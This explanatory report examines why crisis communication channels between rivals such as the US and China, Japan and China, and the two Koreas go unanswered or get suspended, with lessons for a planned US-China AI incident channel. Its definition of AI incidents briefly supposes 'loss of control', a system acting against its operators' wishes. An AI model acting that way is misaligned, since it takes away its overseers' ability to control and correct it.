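# Why crisis communication channels between rival states fail when an incident happens, and how an AI incident channel could avoid it

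## What is a crisis communication channel, and what counts as its failure?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving artificial intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Governments have often cut or ignored such channels when an accident made them useful, so the practical question is how to build this one so that both governments keep using it during an incident.

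A crisis communication channel is any standing arrangement that lets two governments or militaries reach each other quickly in an emergency. Rival states nearly always have some way to talk, through embassies or a friendly third country, but without a standing arrangement they would have to find the right person and agree on a means of communication during the emergency. A channel settles those matters beforehand. *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller's history of the subject, repeats the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that facilities of this kind "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them".

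### The hotline of 1963

The best-known channel came out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain over them largely through ordinary diplomatic messages, some of which took many hours to arrive. At one of the worst moments, Kennedy and his advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and based their decisions on guesses about what Moscow intended. In Miller's reading, both leaders urgently wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but people on both sides feared one would happen anyway.

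In a working paper of 12 December 1962, American officials warned that an accident, or an officer acting without orders, can look deliberate to the other side. A government that misreads such an event during a crisis may retaliate quickly and disproportionately. A direct line would let the side that knows what happened explain it before the other side acts on a wrong guess. This is a fairly narrow job, and it assumes that both governments want the explanation to get through, which was easy to assume just after the Cuban missile crisis.

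Diplomats had raised the idea as early as 1958, without success. Moscow accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June, and the link began working on 30 August.

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the Washington-Moscow hotline, an operator in Washington typed a message in English on a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed text down a wire. An encoding machine scrambled the text, which then ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, where another teleprinter printed it in English. Moscow wrote in Russian, so each government had to supply the other with four sets of machines for its own language and spare parts for a year. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' messages about running the link and served as a backup if the cable broke. Each government prepared the tapes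 that held the encryption keys for its outgoing messages and handed them to the other's embassy in its own capital.

The negotiators wrote much less about how governments had to handle messages. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to send messages or reply to them. The negotiators also didn't list the events that would call for a message. The American working paper had argued that specifying every such situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, so the leaders themselves would judge what counted as an emergency.

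The 1963 link carried text and had no telephone, although people remember it as a red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some now use the same image for the AI channel. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, an article on why Beijing so seldom uses its crisis lines with Washington, explain that text was chosen because it would "allow time to carefully read and then respond". A leader on the telephone must answer within seconds, probably through an interpreter, while a leader reading a message can consult advisers first. Schelling worried about "the mischievous influence of haste" in a crisis, and a written link looks like a sensible compromise between the diplomatic cable, which had been too slow in 1962, and a conversation that leaves no time to think. The link stayed text-based through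 later upgrades, which added satellites, then fax by 1986 and email from January 2008.

### Kinds of channel

Other governments copied the idea, and many put the line below the leader's office. The level determines who can answer, how often anyone calls and how much the person at the other end can promise.

A hotline in the strict sense is a dedicated, secured link between two named offices, by text, voice or video. When the offices belong to the two leaders, whoever answers can commit the state. Washington and Beijing announced a secure telephone line between their presidents in April 1998. Miller points out that a leader-to-leader line bypasses the normal policy process by design and can leave most of the government and the military uninformed for a time. It is also poorly suited to small accidents, since few officials will want to wake a president over minor damage to a ship.

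A defence ministry link sits one level below a link between national leaders. The main one between the United States and China is the Defense Telephone Link (DTL). The two ministries agreed in February 2008 to set it up, and they added video in 2015. Ministers and top commanders can use it to deal with trouble between their forces without involving the two presidents, at least at first.

A deconfliction line is a military channel that working-level officers use to keep forces operating near each other from colliding. American and Russian air operations centres had one during the war in Syria, and press reports from 2017 said they used it up to ten or twelve times a day. Such a line is very different from the 1963 hotline. The officers discuss where the aircraft are, and they have practised that conversation many times before anything goes wrong.

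Regular safety meetings barely fit the definition, because nobody can convene one within the hour. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998, the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The American and Soviet navies had the older Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which they were to resolve mishaps themselves before politicians had to. Meetings do little on the day of an accident, but they let the two sides settle what their ships and aircraft should do, and let the people who may have to call each other get acquainted.

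The last kind is a duty to notify, an agreement that certain events require a message. In 1971, alongside a revision of the hotline agreement, Washington and Moscow negotiated a separate accord on accidents. It named some of the circumstances in which they would use the hotline, including to give notice of missile launches and other activities that the other side might misunderstand. In 1987 they created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital staffed around the clock, which came to carry the notifications that various arms control treaties require. The United States and China have a weaker version, a nonbinding 2014 memorandum in which they undertook to tell each other about "major military activities". They later named the DTL as a way to do this.

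A duty to notify differs from the other kinds of channel because a rule already requires the message. With an ordinary hotline, somebody has to decide during an incident that the event deserves a call and that calling will not look weak or guilty. A duty to notify mostly settles that decision in advance, though people can still break the rule.

### Four ways to fail

Writers on hotlines often say that a channel "failed" without saying what happened on the line. This section therefore separates four events. In the examples below, a military aircraft from state B has strayed over the coast of state A and crashed there.

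| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A declared decision to stop using a channel or to cancel its meetings | A announces that it is closing the line between the defence ministries and calling off this year's naval safety talks. |
| Non-answer | One side sends a call or message, and the other does not take it or reply | B's defence minister rings to explain the crash, and nobody in A's ministry picks up. |
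| Non-use | The channel is open, but neither side tries it during the incident | Duty officers sit at both ends of a working line while the two governments argue through press conferences. |
| Late or empty answer | A reply comes too late to affect events, or has nothing in it that the caller can use | A rings back on the third day, or rings back at once, reads out a protest and hangs up. |

An unused line has not failed if nothing has happened that would call for it, and a government that explains itself fully through its ambassador loses little by not using the hotline. What counts as late depends on the event. A reply within three days may be soon enough in a dispute about wreckage, but a reply after three hours would be useless during a missile alarm. A receipt, which confirms only that the message has arrived, is not an empty answer. It commits the receiver to nothing, but it lets the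 caller know that the line works and that somebody has the text, and it becomes a problem if no answer follows.

A channel can make a crisis worse without failing under the definitions above, because it can carry a threat as quickly as an apology. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit" and describes how an angry Soviet message sent over it in 1967 intensified a crisis. It is fair to ask whether a slower channel would have been better for the two governments, but engineers and protocol officers can't answer that question.

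These distinctions are useful in practice because an unanswered call can have quite different causes. Suppose B's minister telephones A's ministry and nobody answers. A cable may be down. The line may be working, but the duty officer may not be allowed to answer until somebody senior decides A's position. Or A's leaders may know that B is calling and have told everyone not to answer. B's minister would find it hard to tell which of these had happened.

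A broken cable is an engineering problem, which a second route, spare parts and regular tests can address. Missing authorisation is a problem within one government, which can settle in advance who may pick up and what that person may say without asking. Freeman and McFarland think this obstacle is a serious one in China, where nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a response. Neither remedy helps when a government deliberately refuses to talk. That government has a reason for refusing, so the caller has to change what it expects to gain or lose by answering, or find a channel on which refusing has worse consequences.

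The other failures can also be accidental or deliberate. A channel may go unused because officials forgot it existed, which an exercise can fix, or because leaders preferred to confront the other side in public. A reply may be late because translation was slow or because leaders decided to make the other side wait.

The designers of the 1963 hotline put nearly all their effort into one item on this list, the cable. The annex to their agreement provides for a back-up circuit, spare parts and cost sharing. The agreement's only provision on authority is prompt delivery to the head of government, and it has none on willingness. The engineering also had limits, and in 1983 a group at Harvard University warned that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". The negotiators' omission of willingness is understandable, because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened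 both sides and they could take willingness for granted, as their successors in Washington and Beijing cannot.

### What an AI incident is

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through malfunction, misuse, theft or loss of control. For example, a system that runs part of a power grid could malfunction and shut it down, or criminals could misuse a model to write malicious software that spreads across borders. Theft means that somebody copies a company's most capable model and puts it to dangerous use. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. The definition includes near misses because they can also be worth a warning if the same thing could soon happen in the other country.

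The two governments have published no definition of their own. When the agreement became public, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was only a little more specific, describing the channel's purpose as rapid warning of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

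The two governments' reasons for wanting a channel are easier to find. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites officials who said that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. The worry is similar to the one in the American working paper of 1962. A text from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that governments already deep in mistrust could easily interpret a cyber incident involving AI as intentional escalation. If a hospital network or a port goes down and the evidence points to a foreign AI system, the victim's government has to guess whether it was an attack, a crime or a mistake, and the foreign government may be the only one that knows.

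The same text gives a second reason, which has less to do with the rivals' suspicion of each other. AI may lower the technical barriers to misusing biology, giving small groups or even individuals abilities that once belonged to state laboratories. Neither China nor the United States would benefit from that. A warning about such a group ought to be among the easier ones to send because the culprit is a third party, although the sender may still have to admit whose model the group used.

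## What happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing in a crisis?

Between 1998 and 2020, the United States and China set up five channels meant for crises or for the accidents that cause them. The MMCA and the presidential telephone link date from 1998, and the DTL from 2008. Freeman and McFarland list two later ones, a hotline on cybercrime and related issues in 2016 and a Crisis Communications Working Group in 2020.

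Some of these offered less than their names suggest. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for the US Congress, writes that the MMCA only arranged meetings and contained no agreement on how to communicate during a crisis. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023), Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, recalls a late-1990s maritime agreement, evidently the same one, as a way for the American commander in the Pacific to "get through quickly and directly" to his Chinese equivalent. "It didn't work," he says. If Green remembers correctly, Washington expected the agreement to provide quick, direct contact that China had never promised.

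### The embassy bombing of 1999

Early on 8 May 1999, Beijing time, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the alliance's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists and wounded 21 embassy staff. Washington called it a mistake. A telephone link between the American and Chinese presidents had existed for about a year, but when President Bill Clinton tried to call the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, Jiang refused the call for several days.

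Other Chinese officials were talking to the Americans throughout. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, a vice foreign minister called in the American ambassador that same afternoon. On 10 May the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave the ambassador four demands: an official apology, a full investigation, a published report and severe punishment for those responsible. The same day, the ministry announced that China was suspending high-level military exchanges and the human rights dialogue, and postponing talks on arms control, non-proliferation and international security. The Chinese government was therefore ready to protest to the ambassador well before its leader would listen to the president's explanation.

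Clinton and Jiang did not speak until the night of 14 May, more than six days after the bombing. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’* reported that the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Li Zhaoxing, had gone to the White House on 13 May and conveyed Jiang's readiness to talk. Clinton wrote his condolences in a guest book during a meeting with Li. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Clinton expressed regret on the call and promised an investigation, and Jiang acknowledged the apology and repeated China's demands.

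An earlier call probably wouldn't have changed much. Clinton and other American leaders had apologised in public several times, so Beijing already had the American explanation but didn't believe it. When an American envoy brought the results of the investigation to Beijing on 16 June, Chinese officials told him they were not convinced that the bombing was a mistake. The two governments nevertheless agreed in July on $4.5 million for the casualties and in December on $28 million for the damaged embassy. By 2000, according to Kan, military ties were close again.

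### The EP-3 collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

American commanders had worried about such an accident. A few weeks earlier, Admiral Dennis Blair, who led US forces in the Pacific, had told his defence attaché in Beijing to warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), an oral history of the crisis, Blair says he never learned whether the warning went any further than the meeting where the attaché delivered it.

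The American ambassador in Beijing was Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had held Blair's job before him. When a Chinese naval officer asked him in 1997 what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995-96, Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By 2001 he had plenty of numbers to call, but Kan reports that neither the foreign ministry nor the Chinese military would answer or return his calls right after the collision.

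Accounts differ on how long this lasted, mostly because they measure different things. Freeman and McFarland say that the foreign ministry waited 12 hours. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who handled the crisis in Washington, gives a similar figure in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an interview from an archive of diplomats' recollections. He says that an assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, received Prueher at 7 pm, "almost 12 hours after the event". Prueher remembers the ministry summoning him at about nine that evening. Their recollections differ by a couple of hours, which is unsurprising after so many years, but both men describe the wait for a first meeting.

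A figure of 24 hours comes from a different incident, a confrontation at sea in March 2009. A third figure for the EP-3 comes from Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, who says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese took three days to respond. Johnson places Moriarty at the meeting on the first evening, so Moriarty probably means three days until a useful response. That fits the wait to see the crew. The foreign ministry had said that American officials could visit the crew on the second day, but the officer in charge on Hainan turned them away. They got a few minutes with the aircraft's captain late on 3 April. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the defence ministry.

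The leaders went even longer without speaking. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed, according to Green, who was then on the White House staff. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, remembers frustration in the White House that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defence minister would not come to the phone. Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April. Qian Qichen, a former foreign minister whom the Americans often dealt with, went with him and was "not available" when Secretary of State Colin Powell called.

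The first evening's meeting also involved little real discussion. Zhou accused the Americans of invading Chinese airspace, ramming the fighter and landing without permission, and he demanded an apology and reparations. Prueher rejected every point. They argued for about two days over who had hit whom before Prueher, with Powell's approval, dropped the subject and began negotiating how the United States would express regret. On 11 April he signed a letter saying the United States was sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the airfield had not received the plane's distress call. China then released the crew.

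Prueher and Zhou reached that settlement largely face to face. Prueher also had two private contacts close to Jiang. He had drunk tea with them before the crisis, and he used them when he suspected that the foreign ministry was not relaying his words accurately. He calls them the "capillaries" of the negotiation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes China as delaying and then refusing engagement in both 1999 and 2001. This overstates the refusals, which came from particular levels of government. Jiang eventually spoke to Clinton in 1999, and Zhou met Prueher repeatedly in 2001, although that crisis ended without a call between the presidents.

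Beijing said publicly that it was holding out because Washington owed it an apology. But Blair later learned at a seminar in Beijing that officials there had received five conflicting reports from Hainan and had not known what to do.

Washington cut contacts as well. A Pentagon memo of 30 April 2001 outlined a suspension of military contacts with China. The White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts case by case. No American defense secretary visited China again until October 2005. China is not alone in suspending military talks in protest, since the United States had also done so in 1989, after the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square.

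### A line between the defence ministries

In February 2004 the Pentagon formally proposed a hotline to the Chinese military. The Pentagon waited more than three years for an encouraging reply, and the two sides signed the agreement on the hotline, called the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), in February 2008.

The procedure is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, one capital sends the other a request for a call or videoconference between senior officials, who then talk over encrypted lines. The agreement gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond. The officials can talk immediately, but a ministry that takes a whole day to answer has not broken the agreement, which would also have allowed the 12-hour wait of 2001.

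David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for greetings on Chinese holidays. When the subject was more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then "Nothing would happen." The first operational use, in May 2008, also involved an uncontentious subject. The American commander in the Pacific called a Chinese general about two US transport planes taking relief supplies to Sichuan after an earthquake.

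A harder test came in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, recalls that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries spoke some 24 hours later. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used the hotline. Both accounts can be true if other American officials made the calls, but in that case the Pentagon did not try its new link at the level of the two ministers. In Kan's account, the Chinese military did not agree to use the DTL until May 2011, more than three years after the signing. Calls became more routine after that, and in 2013 the two countries' defence chiefs and top generals spoke by telephone several times.

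Regular use of the DTL in quiet periods did not make it the obvious choice in a crisis. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. The Americans asked for it back by radio, and the Chinese ship acknowledged their messages but ignored the request. The radio was therefore working, and this is the closest the record comes to a case where one side confirmed receiving a message but gave no answer. Freeman and McFarland add that nobody seems to have used the DTL during the incident. If so, Washington was partly responsible for the failure, since it could have asked for a call.

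### Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon in 2023

When Lloyd Austin became defence secretary in 2021, he approached General Xu Qiliang, a senior figure in the commission that commands China's armed forces. Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, replied publicly that the United States could not keep strengthening its forces in the region and also say it wanted a hotline (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Beijing was already setting political conditions for talks that the Pentagon thought should have none.

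In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, both tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and could not. On 5 August Beijing published a list of what it was calling off. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) names three military dialogues that China cancelled:

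- the talks between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of each country's forces in a region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting between defence officials
- the MMCA meetings

China also suspended civilian cooperation, including on the return of illegal immigrants and legal assistance in criminal cases. The ministry said this was because Pelosi had gone to Taiwan despite China's strong opposition.

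China's decision to cancel the MMCA meetings makes more sense as a response to a political visit than as a safety measure. The Pentagon was known to want the meetings, and China could withdraw them without using force. But the meetings exist to prevent collisions, and China cancelled them just as the two militaries had more reason to worry about one.

The visit was deliberate, and each government knew what the other intended and believed it was acting within its rights. American officials later compared the episode to watching two trains on a collision path. An answered call might have helped the two militaries keep their forces apart, but it would not have settled the dispute. In November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and announced that they would resume a range of dialogues. Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that month.

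The improvement lasted about ten weeks. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather research craft. Austin asked to speak to Wei immediately after the shootdown, according to a Pentagon statement in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but Wei declined. Around the time the Pentagon was seeking this conversation, the State Department called off a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

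Tan explained the refusal on 9 February, five days after the request. He said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created "the required atmosphere for dialogue", according to China Daily. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a government choosing not to answer, because the request arrived, the minister knew who wanted to talk and about what, and his ministry publicly confirmed that it had refused. Wilder says that Biden also asked many times to talk to Xi during the incident, without success.

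High-level military communication stayed cut for most of 2023, and the two militaries had at least two dangerous encounters in that time. In May a Chinese fighter crossed in front of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and in June a Chinese destroyer sailed across the path of an American destroyer. Beijing blamed Washington for the encounters. *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) recounts that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore high-level military contacts. This was nine months after Austin's request.

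### Two contacts that worked

The DTL had worked in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might provoke a military crisis with China before the American election. Participants in Track 2 talks, unofficial meetings of experts and retired officers, told the US defence establishment about this fear. Milley then used the DTL to assure his Chinese counterpart that no such crisis was coming.

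This success deserves some caution, because the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Chinese side was frightened, and Milley was calling to tell it what it hoped to hear. Neither general had to defend anything his own forces had just done. The balloon call would have been different, because Austin wanted to explain an American shootdown that Beijing was publicly condemning. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Chinese leaders welcome a call when they think an American attack may be near. That is plausible, but one call is not much evidence for it. Milley's call also depended on people outside the channel, who had told the Pentagon what he needed to say.

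In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. China intervened. Later in the decade the Eisenhower administration agreed to regular talks between ambassadors, although neither government recognised the other and President Dwight Eisenhower, by some counts, threatened China with nuclear weapons as many as eight times. The two governments quietly kept the talks going until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971.

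By some accounts the meetings were little more than organised shouting matches. Freeman and McFarland nevertheless report that the meetings have been credited with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments. It is hard to know how much of that credit they deserve, because we don't know what would have happened without them. But the two hostile governments did keep meeting through crises at least as serious as the ones that interrupted later channels, and they did it with low-profile diplomats and little publicity. Neither had an embassy in the other's capital that it could close as a lesser protest, which may have made the talks harder to give up.

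### Contacts stop, then negotiations start

The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of failure. A dash means that the record here shows no failure of that kind.

| Case | Suspension | Non-answer | Non-use | Late or empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | China suspends military exchanges and the human rights dialogue | Jiang refuses Clinton's call | – | The presidents speak after more than six days |
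| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Washington limits military contacts afterwards | Bush fails 12 times to reach Jiang | – | The foreign ministry sees the ambassador after about 12 hours and makes accusations |
| Surveillance ship, 2009 | – | American calls ring unanswered | Gates does not use the DTL | The militaries speak after some 24 hours |
| Underwater drone, 2016 | – | The Chinese ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them | Neither side seems to try the DTL | – |
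| Milley's reassurance, 2020 | – | – | – | – |
| Pelosi visit, 2022 | China cancels three military dialogues | Austin and Milley cannot reach their counterparts | – | – |
| Balloon, 2023 | Washington calls off Blinken's visit | Wei declines Austin's call | – | China gives its reason in public after five days |
| Ambassadorial talks, 1950s to 1971 | – | – | – | – |

In all six troubled cases, Beijing at some point did not answer, and there is no evidence that broken equipment was the reason. Better cables and telephones would not have helped Clinton, Bush or Austin. Most of the cases also involve more than one kind of failure, often at different levels of government. In 2001, for example, Bush could not get through while his ambassador was negotiating in person.

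Freeman and McFarland also find that China usually stops talking during a crisis, suspends or ends routine military contacts, and negotiates about new ones afterwards. The Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996 led to negotiations on the presidential link of 1998. Agreement on the DTL followed a year in which China tested an anti-satellite missile and refused American warships shelter in Hong Kong ahead of a storm. In 2014 the two governments concluded memoranda on military notifications and safe behaviour after Washington indicted Chinese hackers and China pulled out of a cybersecurity working group. The Crisis Communications Working Group of 2020 came after quarrels over the pandemic, China's expulsion of American journalists and the closure of the Chinese consulate in Houston.

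The timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because Washington and Moscow also built their hotline after a crisis, and frightened governments would naturally take more interest in one. But Soviet and American leaders used their link in later crises, whereas Beijing has mostly left Washington's calls unanswered. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China values the negotiations as a way to repair relations and is much less interested in rapid communication during the next emergency. That fits most of the record, though Milley's call is an exception.

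In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". The Watch reported that they would meet again to finalise the details. Six months earlier CSIS, a think tank in Washington, had called military communication between the two countries limited and said they had no crisis management channels, although five existed on paper.

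## Which channels between other rivals failed, and which held?

Rivals other than China also go silent in a crisis, though some do answer each other. North Korea has repeatedly cut its lines to the South, and in 2022 India took two days to explain that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. This section begins with Japan's dealings with China, which show how Beijing treats a caller other than Washington.

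### Japan and China

Japan and China took about a decade to agree on a way for their militaries to communicate. The arrangement began in 2018 with annual meetings, but its planned hotline did not open until 31 March 2023 (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Establishment of the Hotline Between Japan-China Defense Authorities*, 2023). The two defence ministers, Yasukazu Hamada and Li Shangfu, first used it on 16 May, when they talked for about 20 minutes and welcomed the start of operations (Japan Ministry of Defense, *First telephone call of the Hotline Between Japan-China Defense Authorities*, 2023).

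Unnamed Japanese officials say this courtesy call was the only one, at least up to the summer of 2025. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*, which relays their complaints, also reports a clause Beijing had pushed for, which allows up to 48 hours before a conversation begins. The DTL agreement has a very similar clause, so Beijing seems to ask for the delay regardless of which country it is negotiating with.

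The first known test came on 4 July 2024, when the Japanese destroyer Suzutsuki, which was watching Chinese military drills, entered Chinese territorial waters off Zhejiang province for about 20 minutes. TVB News' *Chinese vessels fired warning shots to Japanese Destroyer entered Chinese territorial waters* (2025) cites a Kyodo news agency report that the ship's electronic chart did not show the boundary because a switch was off. Kyodo's diplomatic sources also said that Chinese vessels fired at least two warning shots, which Tokyo denies.

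Tokyo privately told Beijing that the ship had strayed in by mistake, again according to Kyodo's sources. In public, the defence minister, Minoru Kihara, would not confirm that it had been there, although the navy had replaced its captain that same month, according to Stars and Stripes' *Japan replaces captain of destroyer accused of straying into Chinese waters* (2024). Governments will sometimes admit to a rival what they won't admit to their own press, and a hotline is a good place to do it, but Tokyo did not use the hotline for this admission.

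Seven weeks later, on 26 August, a Chinese military aircraft entered Japanese airspace, the first such violation Japan had recorded. China's defence ministry said the two sides were communicating through diplomats (Jiang, 2024, *China, Japan dealing with plane issue through diplomatic channels*). China eventually told Japan that the pilot had been reacting to turbulence. Japanese officials thought turbulence could not account for so large a deviation, and they declined to say when they had received the explanation, according to ABC News' *Japan will watch China's military after Beijing admits violating Japanese airspace*.

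Japanese officials say that in both cases they also tried to arrange a senior-level conversation through the hotline, but "the Chinese side did not agree". They say the same about two episodes in the summer of 2025, when Chinese fighters flew close to Japanese aircraft, once within about 45 metres. A former cabinet official who helped create the line admitted that the two governments had wanted different things from it. Tokyo wanted immediate contact, while Beijing appears to expect diplomats to arrange the conversation first. Another official suspected that Chinese working-level officers may not answer without approval from above, the same obstacle that Freeman and McFarland describe. This is only the Japanese account, but it fits Beijing's public remark about diplomatic channels.

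At a meeting in Malaysia in November 2025, Japan's new defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, pressed his Chinese counterpart on operating the hotline reliably, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Japan-China Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025). He had reason to use it about five weeks later, on 6 December, when a fighter from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning directed its radar at a Japanese fighter southeast of Okinawa for about three minutes. Two hours later a Chinese fighter did the same to another Japanese aircraft, on and off, for half an hour. The ministry's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) gives these times and reports that nobody was hurt. A fighter's radar can search the sky or help aim a missile, and a pilot who detects the beam may not know which the other pilot intends.

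The public argument that followed was largely about a radio message. On 9 December a Chinese media outlet released what it said was a recording of the Chinese navy telling a Japanese ship about flight training in advance. According to the Chinese defence ministry, as reported in Asia News Network's *Japan’s Defence Minister Koizumi to speak with British, Philippine counterparts* (2025), the navy also said aircraft would fly mainly to the south of the carrier for about six hours from 3 p.m. Both radar incidents fell within those six hours, whether 3 p.m. meant Chinese or Japanese time.

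The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) confirmed the next day that one of its ships had received and acknowledged a short message about flight training. But the ministry said China had not specified the scale of the training or the airspace, and had issued none of the usual formal warnings to pilots and ships. Koizumi called the information insufficient, according to Jiji Press's *Koizumi Raps China’s Info Prior to Radar Incident as Insufficient* (2025). His ministry added that the main issue was the half hour of radar use, regardless of what notice China had given.

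The two governments therefore agreed that the message had arrived, but not on whether it had told Japan enough. The Japanese ship had in effect acknowledged the message, and a Chinese spokesman publicly used this against Japan, answering its complaint by saying that "the Japanese side received the radio message". A navy that sees its acknowledgements used this way may become slower to give them.

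*Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (Jiji Press, 2025) cites sources who said the hotline did not appear to be working after the incident. It suggests that this failure led to the conflicting accounts of what happened. That probably overstates how much the hotline could have helped, since the two militaries had already communicated by radio. A senior Japanese officer was more sceptical: "Even if we can communicate (with the Chinese side), things will happen." Over the next ten days Koizumi discussed the incident with officials from the United States, Italy and NATO, and arranged further calls to win support for Japan's position.

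Relations have not recovered much. In July 2026 Japan's foreign minister said he had talked briefly with his Chinese counterpart when they ran into each other at a regional meeting. The two governments disagreed about whether the conversation had taken place, according to Japan Today's *China and Japan differ on whether their foreign ministers spoke last week*.

### The two Koreas

North and South Korea have had a hotline, with interruptions, since 1971. In 1973, when the North challenged the sea boundary, American officials discussed at length whether to recommend opening the hotline. Miller writes that in better times the two Koreas have used it every day for routine business.

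The routine has not stopped North Korea from cutting the lines. In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, the South shut down the Kaesong industrial park, where Southern companies employed Northern workers. The North responded by cutting the military line and the liaison line at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border. Both stayed dead until early 2018, when the North was preparing to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in the South. In June 2020 the North cut all the lines again over propaganda leaflets that defectors had been floating across the border, and a week later it blew up the inter-Korean liaison office. It restored contact in July 2021, stopped answering within two weeks because of a US-South Korean military exercise, and started answering again in October.

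The last break came on 7 April 2023, when Northern officers stopped answering the South's twice-daily calls. Pyongyang had suspended the lines in 2016 and 2020, but this time it announced nothing, and its officers never resumed answering. In each break, Pyongyang was reacting to political events or to the South's policies rather than to an accident on the border, but it cut the same lines that the two armies would have needed after an accident.

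By 2026 South Korea's government wanted better relations with the North, but President Lee Jae Myung said in June that all channels, including emergency hotlines, had been cut, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026). On 21 September a mine explosion injured three South Korean soldiers inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two countries. South Korean and UN Command investigators concluded that the North had deliberately planted the mines south of the border line. The North called the findings fabricated.

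With the hotlines dead, the two governments argued in public. In October, South Korea's defence ministry said this showed that every official military hotline was severed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue* (2026). A day earlier Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean official, had complained of loudspeaker warnings and shots from the Southern side, and had promised that the North would use loudspeakers too. To propose military talks about the exact position of the border line, a South Korean deputy minister had to issue a statement addressed to Pyongyang, according to Park (2026), in *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*. The Korea Herald's *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026) reports that in November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the two militaries to resume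 communication.

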